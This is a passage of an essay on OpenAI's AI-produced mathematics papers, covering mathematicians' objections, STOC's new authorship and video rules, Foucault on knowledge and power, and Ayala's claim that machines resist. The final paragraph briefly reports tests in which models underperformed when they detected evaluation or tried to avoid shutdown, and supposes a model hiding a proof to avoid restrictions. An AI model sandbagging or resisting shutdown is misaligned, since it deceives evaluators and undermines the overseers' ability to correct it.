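The release came after a summer of disputes. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported in August that some mathematicians wanted OpenAI to meet the same academic standards they did. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for its results and was meeting those standards. By October it was consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the October papers "the beginning, not the completion".

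Others objected to the release itself. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a statement by an association of professional mathematicians who want to protect their subject from AI. The association wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, called the publication of more than 700 papers at once a display of power, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, reposted the statement.

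In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman complained that people treated the problems as solved on the day the papers appeared. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists until the argument compels agreement. In Friedman's view, Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, but a mathematician who accepts its certificate has not taken part in the dialogue.

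In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the Lean specialists Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into checkable form, but warn that doing it in haste would probably cause lasting damage. Willison (2026) quotes a more personal reaction from Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours on one of the problems and once thought for a few days that he had solved it. Boggan had enjoyed the work and was sad to hear about the proof.

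### Authors who must explain their theorems

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with new rules for its 2027 meeting. A committee of 99 researchers adopted them after "intense debates", according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee explains that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. It expected more papers than it could discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

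The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 submissions were likely, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

Each person may now be an author on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names, and every submission is public. The STOC call for papers also requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. They may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may also use AI with the authors' consent.

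Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and what was difficult about it. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

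This resembles Foucault's examination more closely than most of the systems described so far, because known examiners judge a named person who has prepared for the test. It is also a fairly weak test of understanding, since reviewers can't ask a recording questions and an author could learn a script written by a model. The committee presents the rules as experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

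The rule on poor talks separates a theorem's truth from the paper's acceptance, which usually go together. If a student submits a valid, machine-checked proof of an important theorem but gives a hopeless talk, the committee can keep her paper out of the conference, which may affect whether she gets a job. It can't make the theorem false, and doesn't claim to. It excludes the paper because it thinks people should be able to learn something from one another at a conference.

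### Knowledge without a knower

A theorem that nobody understands fits badly with Aristotle's account, in which the person who wants to know is the one who eventually knows. It fits better with Foucault's, which locates the will to knowledge in institutions and procedures rather than in a person's desire. In October these included lists of open problems, libraries of definitions, a proof checker and companies competing for prestige. Together they could produce a proof of Lech's conjecture even if nobody at OpenAI had ever wondered whether it was true. In Foucault's terms, the savoir was in place, but connaissance, a particular person's grasp of the result, was missing.

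Friedman uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis to show what it is to grasp why a theorem is true. A straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. A reader who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses it at three, and failing will convince them. By contrast, someone who trusts a Lean certificate knows that a theorem is true but may have no idea why.

Foucault's theory can account for knowledge without a knower, but it does little to explain why mathematicians object to the knower's absence. If connaissance is only an effect within a larger field of savoir, a field that runs without it has lost nothing essential. Yet STOC's committee is reorganising a conference to protect connaissance. Boggan's thousands of hours brought him pleasure but no theorem, which is good evidence for Aristotle's side of the argument.

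The October papers also do not confirm Foucault's account, which would have fitted just as well if OpenAI's staff had understood every line. The knower may be only temporarily absent, since mathematicians can study the papers and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

### What power explains and what it leaves alone

OpenAI decided which problems to give the model and which results to publish. Mathematicians had formulated many of the problems long before, but did not choose how the company would use them. In its announcement, OpenAI promises statistics on how many problems the model attempted but mentions no list of the failures. Such a list would help a graduate student choose a thesis topic by showing which of the remaining 3,600 or so problems the model had failed to solve.

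Access is just as unequal. Anyone can download the papers, but only OpenAI can run the model. The company says it is working towards a responsible release. Leech and his colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, together with short summaries of the model's attempts, so outsiders cannot repeat most of the work.

The checker, Lean, came from outside OpenAI. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who works for Amazon's cloud-computing business and is chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean. Human experts check Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib. OpenAI could offer convincing certificates only because other people had built a checker that rival companies and sceptical mathematicians also use.

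Each paper names only "OpenAI" as its author, so the credit went to the company. Friedman notes how unusual this is in mathematics. The name covers the mathematicians on OpenAI's staff without identifying them, and it leaves out everyone whose published work the model learned from. STOC would not accept "OpenAI" in an author list.

The critique of capital can explain much of this. A company can give away 722 papers to advertise a model it will later sell, while keeping the means of producing more. But a public institute with the only copy of such a model would face the same choices about what to release and what to keep.

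None of these decisions affects whether a proof is valid. OpenAI had the model, the money and the publicity, but still had to withdraw three papers over a minus sign. Foucault could accept this, since his account of the Greek origins of mathematics concerned only how the field began. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), he treated mathematics as a special case, the only practice that was a formal science from the start. He could still write a history of which theorems people thought worth proving. The October papers are good evidence against extending power-knowledge to the validity of the proofs.

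The separation is less clear when someone has to check whether a proof is valid. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to comment on the result until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The proof would have been just as valid if Anthropic had not lent him the machine, but Buzzard would have had to take the company's word for it, as most mathematicians without such a machine presumably still do.

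### Can a machine be a party to a power relation?

So far, power has meant what people and companies do to one another, and Foucault limited it to this. In *The Subject and Power* he distinguished power, which acts on people who could act otherwise, from "capacity", the ability to use, change or destroy things. By that distinction, OpenAI has a capacity to run its model but has power only over people.

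The philosopher Jesús Ayala (2026) disagrees. In *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, he argues that excluding everything nonhuman from power relations is itself an exercise of power, and compares it with speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species. He also cites critics who object to Foucault's requirement of freedom because it seems to leave out people under colonial rule, who may have had very little freedom.

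Foucault recommended studying power by looking for resistance, so Ayala looks for resistance in machines. He begins with Martin Heidegger's account of tools that stop being available because they break, go missing or get in the way. Generative AI adds what Ayala calls "oblique generativity", in which a model that is working properly can still produce something relevant that is not what the user asked for.

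He traces this to the way a language model chooses its next fragment of text. The model gives each possible fragment a score z, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how far it favours the highest scores:

probability of a fragment = e^(z/T) / (the sum of e^(z/T) over all possible fragments)

If only two fragments are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 88% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 this rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. The program then draws a fragment at random according to these probabilities and repeats the process.

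Ayala counts a surprising answer as resistance only when someone insists on an exact result, such as a proof of a particular theorem. An answer that fails to provide that result forces the person to reword the prompt or change the settings. Ayala anticipates the objection that this treats a machine as human. He replies that he attributes no intention or consciousness to it and defines resistance by its effect, which is to make the more powerful party adjust.

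That definition is too broad, because a frozen lock also makes a burglar adjust, and a hard theorem makes a mathematician adjust. Ayala's account implies that OpenAI's model was resisting whenever staff had to reword a prompt after a failed proof, but the obvious explanation is that the problem was difficult. He does distinguish a model from a die, because the model's unexpected answers are still relevant to the request. But an answer can be relevant, and therefore useful, without being anyone's action.

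Ayala's technical argument, that a model with no randomness would only be a store of fixed answers, is also weaker than it looks. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the highest-scoring fragment each time, and a model run this way can still write a proof that nobody has written before.

The comparison with speciesism fails for a different reason. Ayala quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who defined speciesism as a bias against the interests of other species. Animals have interests because they can suffer, but Ayala's argument doesn't show that a language model has interests. His point about colonial rule is a good reason to count people who have few choices, but it doesn't apply to things that can't choose at all.

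Much of Ayala's criticism does not depend on the idea that the machine resists. He argues that a company shapes a model's possible answers for profit before any user types a prompt, and that users' prompts and the model's answers then help to adjust the model further. This is a relation between a company and its users, which Foucault's original distinction can accommodate.

Ayala discusses separately, and more cautiously, some tests in which models underperformed when they could detect that they were being evaluated, or tried to avoid being switched off. He says his main argument does not depend on these cases, but they would support his conclusion better than random sampling does. A model that found a proof and hid it to avoid restrictions would at least look like something that could have acted otherwise. Nothing in the published accounts of the October manuscripts suggests that this happened.
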